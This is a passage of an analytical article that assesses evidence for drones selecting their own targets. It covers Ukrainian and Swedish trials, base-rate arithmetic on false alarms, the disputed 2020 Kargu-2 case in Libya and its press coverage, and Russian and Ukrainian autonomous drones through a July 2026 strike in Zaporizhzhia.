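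Letting the software choose the target places far greater demands on the detector than on the rest of the software. When a pilot chooses, a wrong label is only a brief distraction, because the pilot can see that the "tank" is a tractor. If the software acts on its own labels, the same error makes the drone attack the tractor. ZIR's detector has labels for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among others. A label for civilian cars lets the software avoid them, but the shape of a minivan doesn't show whether it is carrying ammunition or a family.

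A drone that can lock on to a target may not have a detector good enough to choose one without a person. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not yet tell targets apart on their own and still relied on people to do it.

### The Ukrainian trial

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence innovation cluster, announced the results of what they called the first large trial of automatic guidance under a single scenario. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies took part with multirotor drones of more than 10 inches that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team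 had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

A drone that locks on at 500 metres does so well before it enters the 200 to 300 metres that a portable jammer covers. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War complained that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble homing on moving targets. Sixteen months later, drones from six companies did both in a trial, although these were fairly large multirotors and the complaint was about small tactical drones generally.

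Two hits out of three is a loose test of reliability. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits three times in four would pass about 84 percent of the time. If all seven products were that accurate, about six should pass, which is what happened. The ministry announced which products passed but not how many hits each made, so their accuracy could also be somewhat better or worse than that.

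It is less clear who chose the vehicle. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that the drones had to "independently acquire" the target and calls the technology "automatic re-targeting", which sounds like software picking something to attack. But the Ukrainian announcement, as relayed by Internetua's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026), uses the word *донаведення*, which means guiding a weapon the rest of the way, and "re-targeting" looks like an awkward translation of it. The ministry says a human still decides whether to strike.

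The published scenario mentions only one vehicle. Even if the software did find it unaided, the test shows only whether the detector can see a vehicle at 500 metres. The scenario includes no civilian traffic, inflatable decoys or surrendering crew, so it doesn't show how the drone would respond to them. It is a reasonable test of terminal guidance, which leaves such judgements to the pilot, but a very incomplete test of a weapon that selects its own targets.

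### The Swedish trial

A trial in January 2026 did include a choice. It was part of the Winter Demo, a three-day event that the arms company BAE Systems Bofors held in Karlskoga, Sweden, with about 20 start-ups and technology companies. The drone, BAE's ALMA, ran software from Scaleout. Scaleout began at Uppsala University in 2018 with machine learning for trucks and turned to military work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

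*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) drew wider attention to the strike in September. According to *Без втручання людей* (Internetua, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of that report, the small drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene.

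People still defined the mission, set the limits and pressed the button to start, and the drone relied on a map drawn by a human, according to the headline of Amir's report. The ranking of targets probably reflected human choices too, so "most valuable" may only mean high on a list that somebody wrote. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that the company's model distinguishes several types of target and that "prioritization logic" on board selects among them according to the mission's requirements. Harpy can similarly put the most threatening radar first, but it uses radio signals instead of pictures.

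Within those limits, the drone, not the pilot, chose which object to attack. If the account is accurate, the flight meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the pilot's presence makes it an operator-supervised one. It is the clearest public case of a small camera drone selecting a target among several, but it barely earns the grade "demonstrated" because the published accounts describe one successful strike and don't give the number of attempts. A drone that chose correctly only four times in ten could easily have got one strike right. BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the strike.

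The radio link also stayed up for the whole exercise. Scaleout advertises autonomy without continuous radio links, and the drone apparently didn't need the link to choose a target. But the standby pilot could have intervened at any moment, so the trial did not test launching a drone that nobody could call back.

A snow-covered military range is an easy place for a drone to avoid mistakes. The accounts mention several objects, but no civilian vehicles and no dummy built to resemble the engineering vehicle. That vehicle had no crew, so the strike couldn't test whether the software would break off an attack if people inside tried to surrender.

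### American projects

American companies have announced similar abilities. TechSpot reports that in a closed military test in central California, a system made by the start-up Scout AI located a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. After someone typed a command, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission, and smaller models of about 10 billion parameters carried it out on a ground vehicle and a drone. The test was closed and the report doesn't describe the conditions needed to judge the choice of target, so the system's ability to choose one is unverified.

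Defense and Munitions describes a test in Florida in which one soldier used software from the company Auterion against three targets at once. The soldier still selected the targets and authorised the use of lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance. Having one operator control several drones reduces the number of people an attack requires.

### Civilians, decoys and people who give up

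Testing on an empty range overstates a detector's reliability because the range contains nothing that the software could wrongly attack. Suppose a district contains 5 military vehicles and 500 civilian ones, and the detector flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and 1 percent of the civilian ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian.

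On average, the detector correctly flags 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 targets and wrongly flags 500 × 0.01 = 5 civilian vehicles. More than half of the vehicles it flags are therefore civilian, even though it classifies about 99 percent of all vehicles correctly. If each drone attacks the first match it finds, it has a roughly even chance of attacking a civilian vehicle.

Changing the assumptions, all still invented, gives very different results:

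| Military / civilian vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |
| 5 / 5 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 5 / 500 | 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 5 / 500 | 60% | 0.1% | 3 | 0.5 | 14% |

The detector is equally good in the first two rows, and only the traffic differs. The same drone might therefore be acceptable on an emptied stretch of front line but disastrous near a town, and the operator's choice of area can do more to prevent mistakes than a better camera. The last row shows what might happen if an engineer raised the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms. The drone attacks fewer civilian vehicles but also misses two of the five military ones.

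By the same reasoning, the 89 percent on a screen like Scaleout's can overstate the chance that a vehicle is military. Suppose that score was accurate on test pictures in which half the vehicles were military, so that it meant odds of about eight to one. In the invented district, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones a hundred to one, so the odds fall to about 8 to 100, or a chance of about 7.5 percent.

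This arithmetic simplifies a real flight, in which a camera captures the same vehicle in hundreds of frames. If the software flagged a vehicle whenever a single frame scored above the threshold, ten independent frames, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would cause it to wrongly flag nearly 10 percent of civilian vehicles. Requiring many frames to agree reduces random errors more than systematic ones, because a van with pipes on its roof may look like a rocket launcher in every frame.

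Makers and ministries rarely publish false-alarm rates, the most important figure here, so the table uses invented numbers. According to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, the Ukrainian ministry reported in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video streams and detect an object in 2.2 seconds. The 70 percent figure comes without a false-alarm rate. Avengers analyses video for people to act on, so its results don't transfer directly to a chip on a drone. If 70 percent replaced 90 percent in the first row of the table, the detector would make 3.5 correct selections for every 5 wrong ones.

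Even when a source gives a false-alarm rate, its meaning can be unclear. CSIS reports a rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that detects drones and missiles by sound. This could mean that 1.6 percent of its alerts are false, which would make it very reliable, or that 1.6 percent of all harmless sounds trigger an alert. In the second case, false alerts could greatly outnumber real ones on a noisy day.

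Decoys cause a different kind of error because an enemy designs them to fool the detector. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS reports that AI software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists them among the main obstacles to target recognition and says they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both statements can be true for a while, because engineers retrain a model on the decoys they know about and the other side then builds new ones. A drone that attacks a decoy usually wastes a warhead, which is more a military problem than a humanitarian one unless the decoy is beside a house, where the strike could hurt civilians.

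Surrender is harder still to detect, because the software has to recognise what a person is doing as well as a shape it can label "infantry". It would need to pick out raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white cloth from a moving camera, and the weapon would then have to break off its attack. Soldiers in this war may have to surrender with only drones nearby. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said of the battlefield, "I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier", only drones, until the moment of surrender. In such cases, a drone's camera may be the only way to see that someone has given up. A pilot with a live video link can see the surrender and hold off.

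### How the assessments of 2025 have aged

In 2025, CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. Software helped with target recognition, tracking and navigation, but systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. Ukrainian forces had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds the country built that year.

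The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. After almost two years of testing, the manufacturer who complained about cameras at 500 metres called the technology "raw". Russian jamming near the front line could cut off drones soon after launch, before they came within range of a target. Both armies were turning instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't block the cable, and the pilot stays in control throughout. The institute also relayed reports from the front of a Russian drone that selects its own targets, but judged talk of an immediate revolution premature.

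The two assessments disagreed about range. CSIS reported that target recognition worked at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in the best conditions, whereas the manufacturer in the institute's assessment couldn't get FPV cameras to recognise anything at half a kilometre. Different cameras may account for much of the gap. Many cheap FPV drones still send coarse analogue video, and a truck that is a hundred pixels wide in a good digital picture may be a smudge in a poor one. CSIS's sources also included companies describing their own products.

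AI terminal guidance, which one manufacturer called raw in 2025, has become an ordinary purchase for Ukraine's armed forces. Six suppliers have passed a common test, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine recommends that the armed forces buy from all of them. The ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It did not disclose the starting number, so these could still be a modest share of all strikes. The ministry also reported that its forces used more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according to the ministry's figures in LB.ua.

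There has been much less public progress on target selection. In 2025 companies described it as a plan or a laboratory project, and in January 2026 a drone selected a target once, on a snowy range in Sweden. The obstacles that CSIS listed, including decoys, fog, snow, darkness and crowded towns, are a bigger problem for a drone that chooses its own target than for one that follows a pilot's mark. No published trial has yet measured how often a drone choosing its own target picks the wrong object when non-targets are also present.

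## Did a drone attack people on its own in Libya in 2020?

In 2020, a small Turkish camera drone called the Kargu-2 may have chosen its own targets in Libya's civil war. The claim became world news in the spring of 2021. It comes almost entirely from a few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), an independent group that investigates breaches of the UN arms embargo.

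In the war, the Government of National Accord, which the UN recognised and Turkey armed, fought the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya who had attacked Tripoli in April 2019. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive. Its troops broke out of Tripoli with Turkish howitzers, rocket launchers and drones, and Haftar's units retreated.

### What the Panel wrote

In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It identified the attackers as "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous system. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator. The Panel called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

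"Fire and forget" is a common military phrase for a missile that needs no more guidance after launch. The Panel added the word "find", which suggests a weapon that also looks for its target. This word is the passage's best support for the idea that the drones acted alone.

Unmanned combat aerial vehicles are armed drones such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which crews fly by remote control. Because the Panel wrote "or", its sentence would still be true if these drones had carried out every attack. In the next paragraph, the Panel wrote that both kinds of weapon harassed the retreating troops, so it evidently believed both were in use. But a weapon that doesn't require a data link may still have one, and an operator may have been watching its video.

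The Panel's words fit at least three possible events. A pilot could have picked a truck on a screen and locked on, and the drone could then have dived without a link to the pilot, as with the terminal guidance that Ukraine now buys. An operator could have set a search area and a target profile, and the drone could have attacked the first match. Or operators could have steered the drones by hand throughout, and the Panel could have taken its description from the product's specifications. Only the second would be an attack by an autonomous weapon. The Panel did not write that a Kargu-2 selected or killed a person.

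In the next paragraph, the Panel wrote that Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems suffered "significant casualties", even when their crews relied on cameras to avoid jamming. Some readers took this phrase to mean dead soldiers. Soldiers may well have died in those vehicles, but the Panel gave no number of deaths, and it credited armed drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating the Pantsirs.

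### What evidence the Panel gave

The sentences about the Kargu-2 have no footnote. Trimble reported in *UN*, an Aviation Week article, that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote belongs to the next sentence, about the jamming of Haftar's drones. A general note for the whole subsection lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, without matching any of them to particular statements.

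The Panel also refers readers to an annex, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2. These annexes document violations of the arms embargo, so they address whether Turkey sent the weapon to Libya. In its list of violations, the Panel calls the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition" and says it identified the weapon on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. Sending the drone broke the embargo however its operators used it, so the Panel had little need to establish whether a person or the drone had chosen the targets.

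The Panel's two paragraphs on the drone attacks include no witness, number of drones or exact place. The Panel gave much more detail to show that the cargo ship Bana had carried weapons to Tripoli, citing written testimony from three crew members, photographs of guns on board, a fuel receipt from the port and gaps in the ship's tracking signal. It also complained that Turkey, like Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, had either not answered its questions about arms supplies or answered without detail.

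### What STM advertised and what it denied

The Kargu-2 is a portable quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* gives its range as five kilometres and reports that the operator can abort an attack in flight. The operator can control the drone manually or, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), program it to attack autonomously without a data link. STM advertises that up to 20 of the drones can work together as a swarm.

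Before the controversy, STM's advertising listed people among the drone's targets. The company claimed that "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" let the drone respond to targets "(i.e. vehicle, person etc.)", as James Vincent quoted in a June 2021 article for The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. STM also claimed that the drone could tell targets apart by facial features, according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

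After the UN report made headlines, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an attack required "a manual operator pressing a button", and that the operator could cancel it at any time before the strike. The EurAsian Times, which relayed the interview, also quoted him as saying that the drone used autonomy only for "navigational purposes and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". He said "we are not there yet" on truly autonomous attacks.

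In his denial, Güleryüz concedes that the drone can carry out most of the steps of an attack itself. By his account, a person only has to select the target, as on the morning flight of the hypothetical loitering munition.

Turkish officials have also been less categorical than STM about what the drone could do. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field", according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He based his denial on how Turkish forces operate, saying that they have a clear procedure for giving the final order and never attack a target they have not identified with complete certainty. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times, but that the drones acted autonomously only on the way to the target area and operators on the ground then decided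 whether to strike.

These statements can all be true if the Kargu-2 had some ability to choose targets and Turkish forces left it switched off. STM's advertising may also have exaggerated the ability, or the denials may have been false. STM wanted to sell an advanced drone in 2020 and to avoid a scandal in 2021, so neither its advertising nor its denial is strong evidence. UNIDIR makes a similar point about contractors' boasts and denials in general. The most credible part of the Turkish account is the admission that the drones were in Libya, because sending them there violated the embargo. According to Military Africa, STM has since advertised the Kargu's "fully autonomous navigation", which is a narrower claim.

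### How a "may have" became a killing

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, but its sentences on the Kargu-2 drew little notice until late May, when New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote about them. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, wrote the Bulletin article. Its title, which appears in RobotShop Community's *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?*, ended with the answer "Quite possibly".

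Within days, other articles had omitted the word "possibly". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by saying that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, and added "if confirmed" only in the next paragraph. DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* described the death of "at least one and perhaps more" opponents. Business Insider's headline described a "rogue" drone hunting a human target without instructions, although even on the most dramatic reading of the UN report, the drones did what someone had programmed them to do.

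Some writers also changed the meaning of the Panel's sentence by cutting words from it. CNET's story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quoted the sentence without the words about unmanned combat aerial vehicles and didn't mark the cut. In *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, Stop Killer Robots replaced the same words with an ellipsis and said the report had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. Both versions left out the remotely piloted aircraft, so autonomous weapons seemed to be the only possible attackers. Axios quoted "hunted down" and "engaged" but left out "remotely".

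Other accounts added details that the UN Panel's passage doesn't contain. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* said the UN report stated that operators had programmed the drones in "autonomous mode" to attack without further human intervention. Neither phrase is in the Panel's passage. The French site behind Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* summed up the news as a killing on 27 March 2020. The government announced its offensive that day, but the Panel gave no date for any Kargu-2 attack. The AI Incident Database's *STM* page uses the same date, though it calls the attack alleged.

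More careful stories appeared at the same time. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the report did not mention whether anyone was hurt. NPR's story also noted that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death, but the version KPBS carried was headlined *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*.

### How researchers read the passage

Kallenborn claimed less than many of the stories that cited the Bulletin article. Kallenborn told The New York Times that someone had clearly used the drone in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether the drone had been free to select its target or had harmed anyone while acting autonomously. Kallenborn said the UN report "heavily implies, but does not state" that it had. Part of Kallenborn's argument, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*,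 was that the Panel had linked autonomous weapons to the "significant casualties" among Haftar's air defences. That link is a fair reason to suspect that people died, but it doesn't show which weapon killed them or who aimed it. In June 2021, Kallenborn told George Mason University, in *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), that the event was not even a "clear example of autonomous weapons usage".

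Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but told The Verge that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the case was new. Armies had used loitering munitions for years, and several manufacturers already claimed that theirs could act autonomously.

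Franke's objection is a good reason to doubt the word "first". Harpy was selecting radars as targets long before 2020, and if Hawley's account is right, a Patriot in automatic mode killed a pilot in 2003. At most, the Libyan case would be the first known killing by a weapon that used machine learning to pick its target, which is roughly how Kallenborn worded the claim.

UNIDIR guessed that the drones could probably detect moving objects and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or apply the law of war. It thought it was impossible to establish whether the drones met a definition of autonomous weapons, partly because the UN report gave "scant technical detail". UNIDIR was more worried that someone had used such an unreliable system in combat at all. It expected the first users of autonomous weapons to be forces that care little about mistakes, rather than rich, cautious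 states.

Writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, Hitoshi Nasu called the debate about a first robot killing "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. The legal questions are whether the weapon could distinguish fighters from civilians and whether commanders used it lawfully, and they arise whether or not anyone died. Image software may struggle to recognise fighters in a civil war because they may wear civilian clothes. It might recognise surrender by a dropped rifle, but an injured soldier may be unable to let go of one. Nasu argues that using such a drone while knowing it could not spare the wounded or those surrendering might amount to ordering that no one be left alive, which international law forbids.

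Nasu assumes that the Kargu-2 can select and attack people, as STM advertised, but doesn't conclude that anyone used it illegally in Libya. That judgement would depend on the area, time limit and target profile that the operators set, and the Panel reported none of these.

### How strong the claim is now

Later accounts have mostly repeated the claim of an autonomous attack and added little evidence. A UN correction dated 18 May 2021 to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) changed only a table row about letters to Italy. The correction came before most of the press coverage, so it gives little evidence of whether the Panel stood by its wording on the Kargu-2. Airforce Technology's profile of the drone still cites the UN as reporting an attack in "a fully autonomous mode". In 2022 Editorji repeated the story of a soldier attacked without an operator's command, alongside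 Güleryüz's statement that at least 20 countries wanted to buy the drone.

Even campaigners have not always treated the case as settled. In March 2022, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, which takes part in the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told Fortune (2022) that with loitering munitions "there is still a human operator making the targeting decision". Her claim is too broad, since Harpy has no such operator, but it is hard to reconcile with the campaign's earlier announcement about Libya.

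The Panel and Turkish military sources agree that the Kargu-2 was present in the Libyan war, so that point is well supported. Its ability to choose its own target is only claimed, first by STM and then by the Panel, and its use of that ability in Libya is also only claimed. Raising the grade to "combat-tested" would require evidence such as a recovered drone's software or mission settings. The evidence that a Kargu-2 killed anyone is even weaker, because the Panel never reported that one had.

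## Have drones chosen their own targets in the war in Ukraine?

Some drones in Ukraine have probably chosen what to hit, though in few documented attacks and within limits that people set. The evidence is better than in the Libyan case because investigators have recovered Russian drones and read some of their software. The strongest evidence is from a Russian attack in July 2026, in which a person chose a gas station and the drone apparently chose what to hit there. The evidence for most other cases is a claim by a manufacturer, an army or an intelligence agency.

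### The test near Chasiv Yar

The earliest claims come from 2023 reports that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua describes these reports in *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, but gives no unit, place or number of strikes, so the attacks are unconfirmed.

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made public a more specific claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near the eastern cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which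 an AI model searched for targets by itself.

Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no radio link and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Based on later flights over the area by piloted drones, the Ukrainians concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

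If that is what happened, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons under both the American and the ICRC definitions, because the operators chose an area and a time and the software chose which soldiers to target. The test resembled the afternoon flight of the hypothetical loitering munition, except that the target profile included people.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Nobody could watch the attacks as they happened. The piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not which weapon had hit them, and both armies were fighting hard for Chasiv Yar at the time.

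The result also gives little information about how well the software worked. With ten drones and about three targets, seven drones may have found nothing, several may have hit the same truck, or some may have crashed on the way. No one could have known if one of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender.

Accounts differ on when the software took over. According to dev.ua, the drones switched modes after flying a set distance. Roman Svitan, a flight instructor and military commentator, told Komersant Ukrainian in *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that "Terminator" is software that starts when a drone loses contact with its operator. In that case, a pilot might have chosen a target before the link failed, which would make the software closer to terminal guidance. Svitan added that the mode starts well beyond the point where the drone could return,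 which keeps a drone that attacks everything it sees away from Ukrainian troops.

The date of the test is also uncertain. "Two years ago" would mean mid-2024, but Komersant Ukrainian places the test during the 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive.

Kokhanovskyy had a commercial reason to talk about the test. He says government restrictions have kept the Terminator project from making progress since then, and officials at the same event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the restrictions. On the other hand, if he had invented the result for publicity, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck. The story is also awkward for a government that says people make the final decision.

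His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy blames the restrictions, but an academic cited by Tom's Hardware concluded that the attack must have shown that forces fight better with people in the loop. If the drones had worked very well, Ukraine would have had a strong reason to relax its rules sooner, but a government may also hold back a weapon that works because it fears mistakes or its allies' reaction. Without the results of the individual flights, the lack of a second test is weak evidence for either explanation.

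### Russia's V2U

In the next well-described case, in May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed six Russian drones flying as a swarm, with wings of different colours so they could recognise one another. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that this model could detect, classify and select targets without an operator's approval for the strike. The drone carried a three-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres and navigated by camera.

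This was probably the V2U, a drone that Ukraine's military intelligence agency later described in similar terms. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* reports that Russian forces used it actively around Sumy, in the north-east, and that the agency said the drone's main feature was that it searched for and selected targets autonomously. Both descriptions include a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer that can run an object detector on the drone itself. The V2U has a Jetson Orin on a Chinese board.

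Those parts can support target selection, but their presence doesn't prove that anyone used it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the drone could use the camera and the Jetson to navigate from stored images, and says its ability to find targets depends on well-trained models. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence has also found the Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Finding the computer is therefore a reason to examine the software, which would show whether the weapon had any target profiles to search for.

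Operators can also fly the V2U manually over a mobile network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian carrier, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. So when a V2U hits a truck, the drone may have chosen the target, or a person watching its video may have.

The Institute for the Study of War cited 30 to 50 launches a day, in groups of two to six, or about 900 to 1,500 a month. Yet The Insider reports that before July 2026 nobody had linked a death to a Russian drone that chose its own target. Pilots may have controlled many of the flights, the drones may often have missed, or they may have killed people without anyone tracing the deaths to them. The launch figure may also be too high.

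Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, says Russian troops used V2U drones to attack gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. According to Gwara Media (2026), he explained that a user can give such a drone a direction and a picture of a warehouse, and tell it to attack the first warehouse it sees. The drone would then choose which building to attack. This clearly describes an autonomous weapon, but Beskrestnov was explaining what the technology allows, and the Kharkiv attacks may have worked differently.

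### The modified Shahed

The Shahed is a much larger long-range attack drone, designed in Iran, that Russia launches at Ukraine in great numbers. In 2025 the Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov wrote on LinkedIn that Russia was testing a version called the MS001. He said it could identify targets without coordinates and select the most valuable one. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported his claims.

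Klochkov supported the claim with a list of parts: a Jetson Orin, a thermal camera, adaptable chips, a satellite receiver that resists false signals, and a radio modem. These would suit a drone that hunts for targets, but the receiver would also suit one that flies to fixed coordinates, and the modem could let the drone report to people or coordinate with other drones. The article mentions no targeting code and no specific strike in which an MS001 chose its own target.

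Beskrestnov evidently didn't think that Shaheds had this ability in regular use. In July 2026 he told NV that adding it was "only a matter of time" (*Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026), and in September he still described it as a future step. Klochkov may have been describing a few prototypes, in which case their statements are compatible. Either way, the claim that the modified Shahed can select targets is unconfirmed.

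### Ukrainian drones with uncertain autonomy

In late May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up said that its GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two small attack drones, had flown its first autonomous missions against Russian targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, said a new mother drone could find, identify and strike targets by itself up to 300 kilometres away, including aircraft and air defences. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous this drone really was, because the Ukrainians were still testing it in the field.

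Days later, Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that drones that attacked Russian aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. People had chosen the airfields. It is less clear whether pilots had already marked particular aircraft when a link failed or the software looked for one itself. A military airfield is a fairly safe place to let software choose, since most of the large aircraft parked there are lawful targets.

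In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua, they said its AI can use a database to distinguish a specific target, lock on to it and guide the drone to the strike, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. But "without a pilot" could mean only that nobody steers the final dive.

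The Ukrainian government uses the word "autonomous" loosely. In June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that Ukrainian drones were autonomously intercepting Shaheds. According to NV, the operator of such an interceptor watches the approaching drones, selects one and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and homes in. This is terminal guidance against an uncrewed aircraft, and it raises few of the problems of a drone that picks out soldiers on the ground.

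### The attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, an accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had controlled the drone. Its sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage.

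The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia builds from plywood and simple parts. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that the ordinary model has a range of up to 40 kilometres and normally needs an operator and a radio link. The AI version uses a camera and a computer instead. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing it around Zaporizhzhia since May. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, its main user was the 50th Varyag brigade, alongside Rubicon, a unit that also tries out new drones.

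Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains how Ukrainian experts believe the drone works. An operator programs it to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. On the way, it navigates with a camera and stored terrain images. As it approaches, software trained to recognise certain objects picks one, such as a propane tank, and the drone dives on it.

| Part of the attack | Who or what did it | Basis for saying so |
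|---|---|---|
| Choosing the gas station | A person, before launch | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| Finding the way | The drone | Terrain images on its computer |
| Choosing an object at the station | Apparently the drone | Target code and the lack of a radio link |
| Final approach | The drone, which hit a wall | Accounts of the strike |

The best-supported part of this account is that the drones had no link to an operator. The recovered drones had no antennas for one, and Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of the half-dozen aircraft in the group was transmitting. A pilot therefore could not have watched the video or corrected a drone's course by radio. A fibre-optic cable could have carried the video instead, but Beskrestnov said after the attack that Russia was still testing a Molniya of that kind, and none of the descriptions of the wreckage mentions a cable.

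A drone that nobody can steer hasn't necessarily chosen its own target. It could have flown to a fixed point, as cruise missiles have done for decades, or dived on a spot that someone had marked in a satellite picture of the station. The terrain images don't show whether the drone chose its target, because it would need them to find its way either way.

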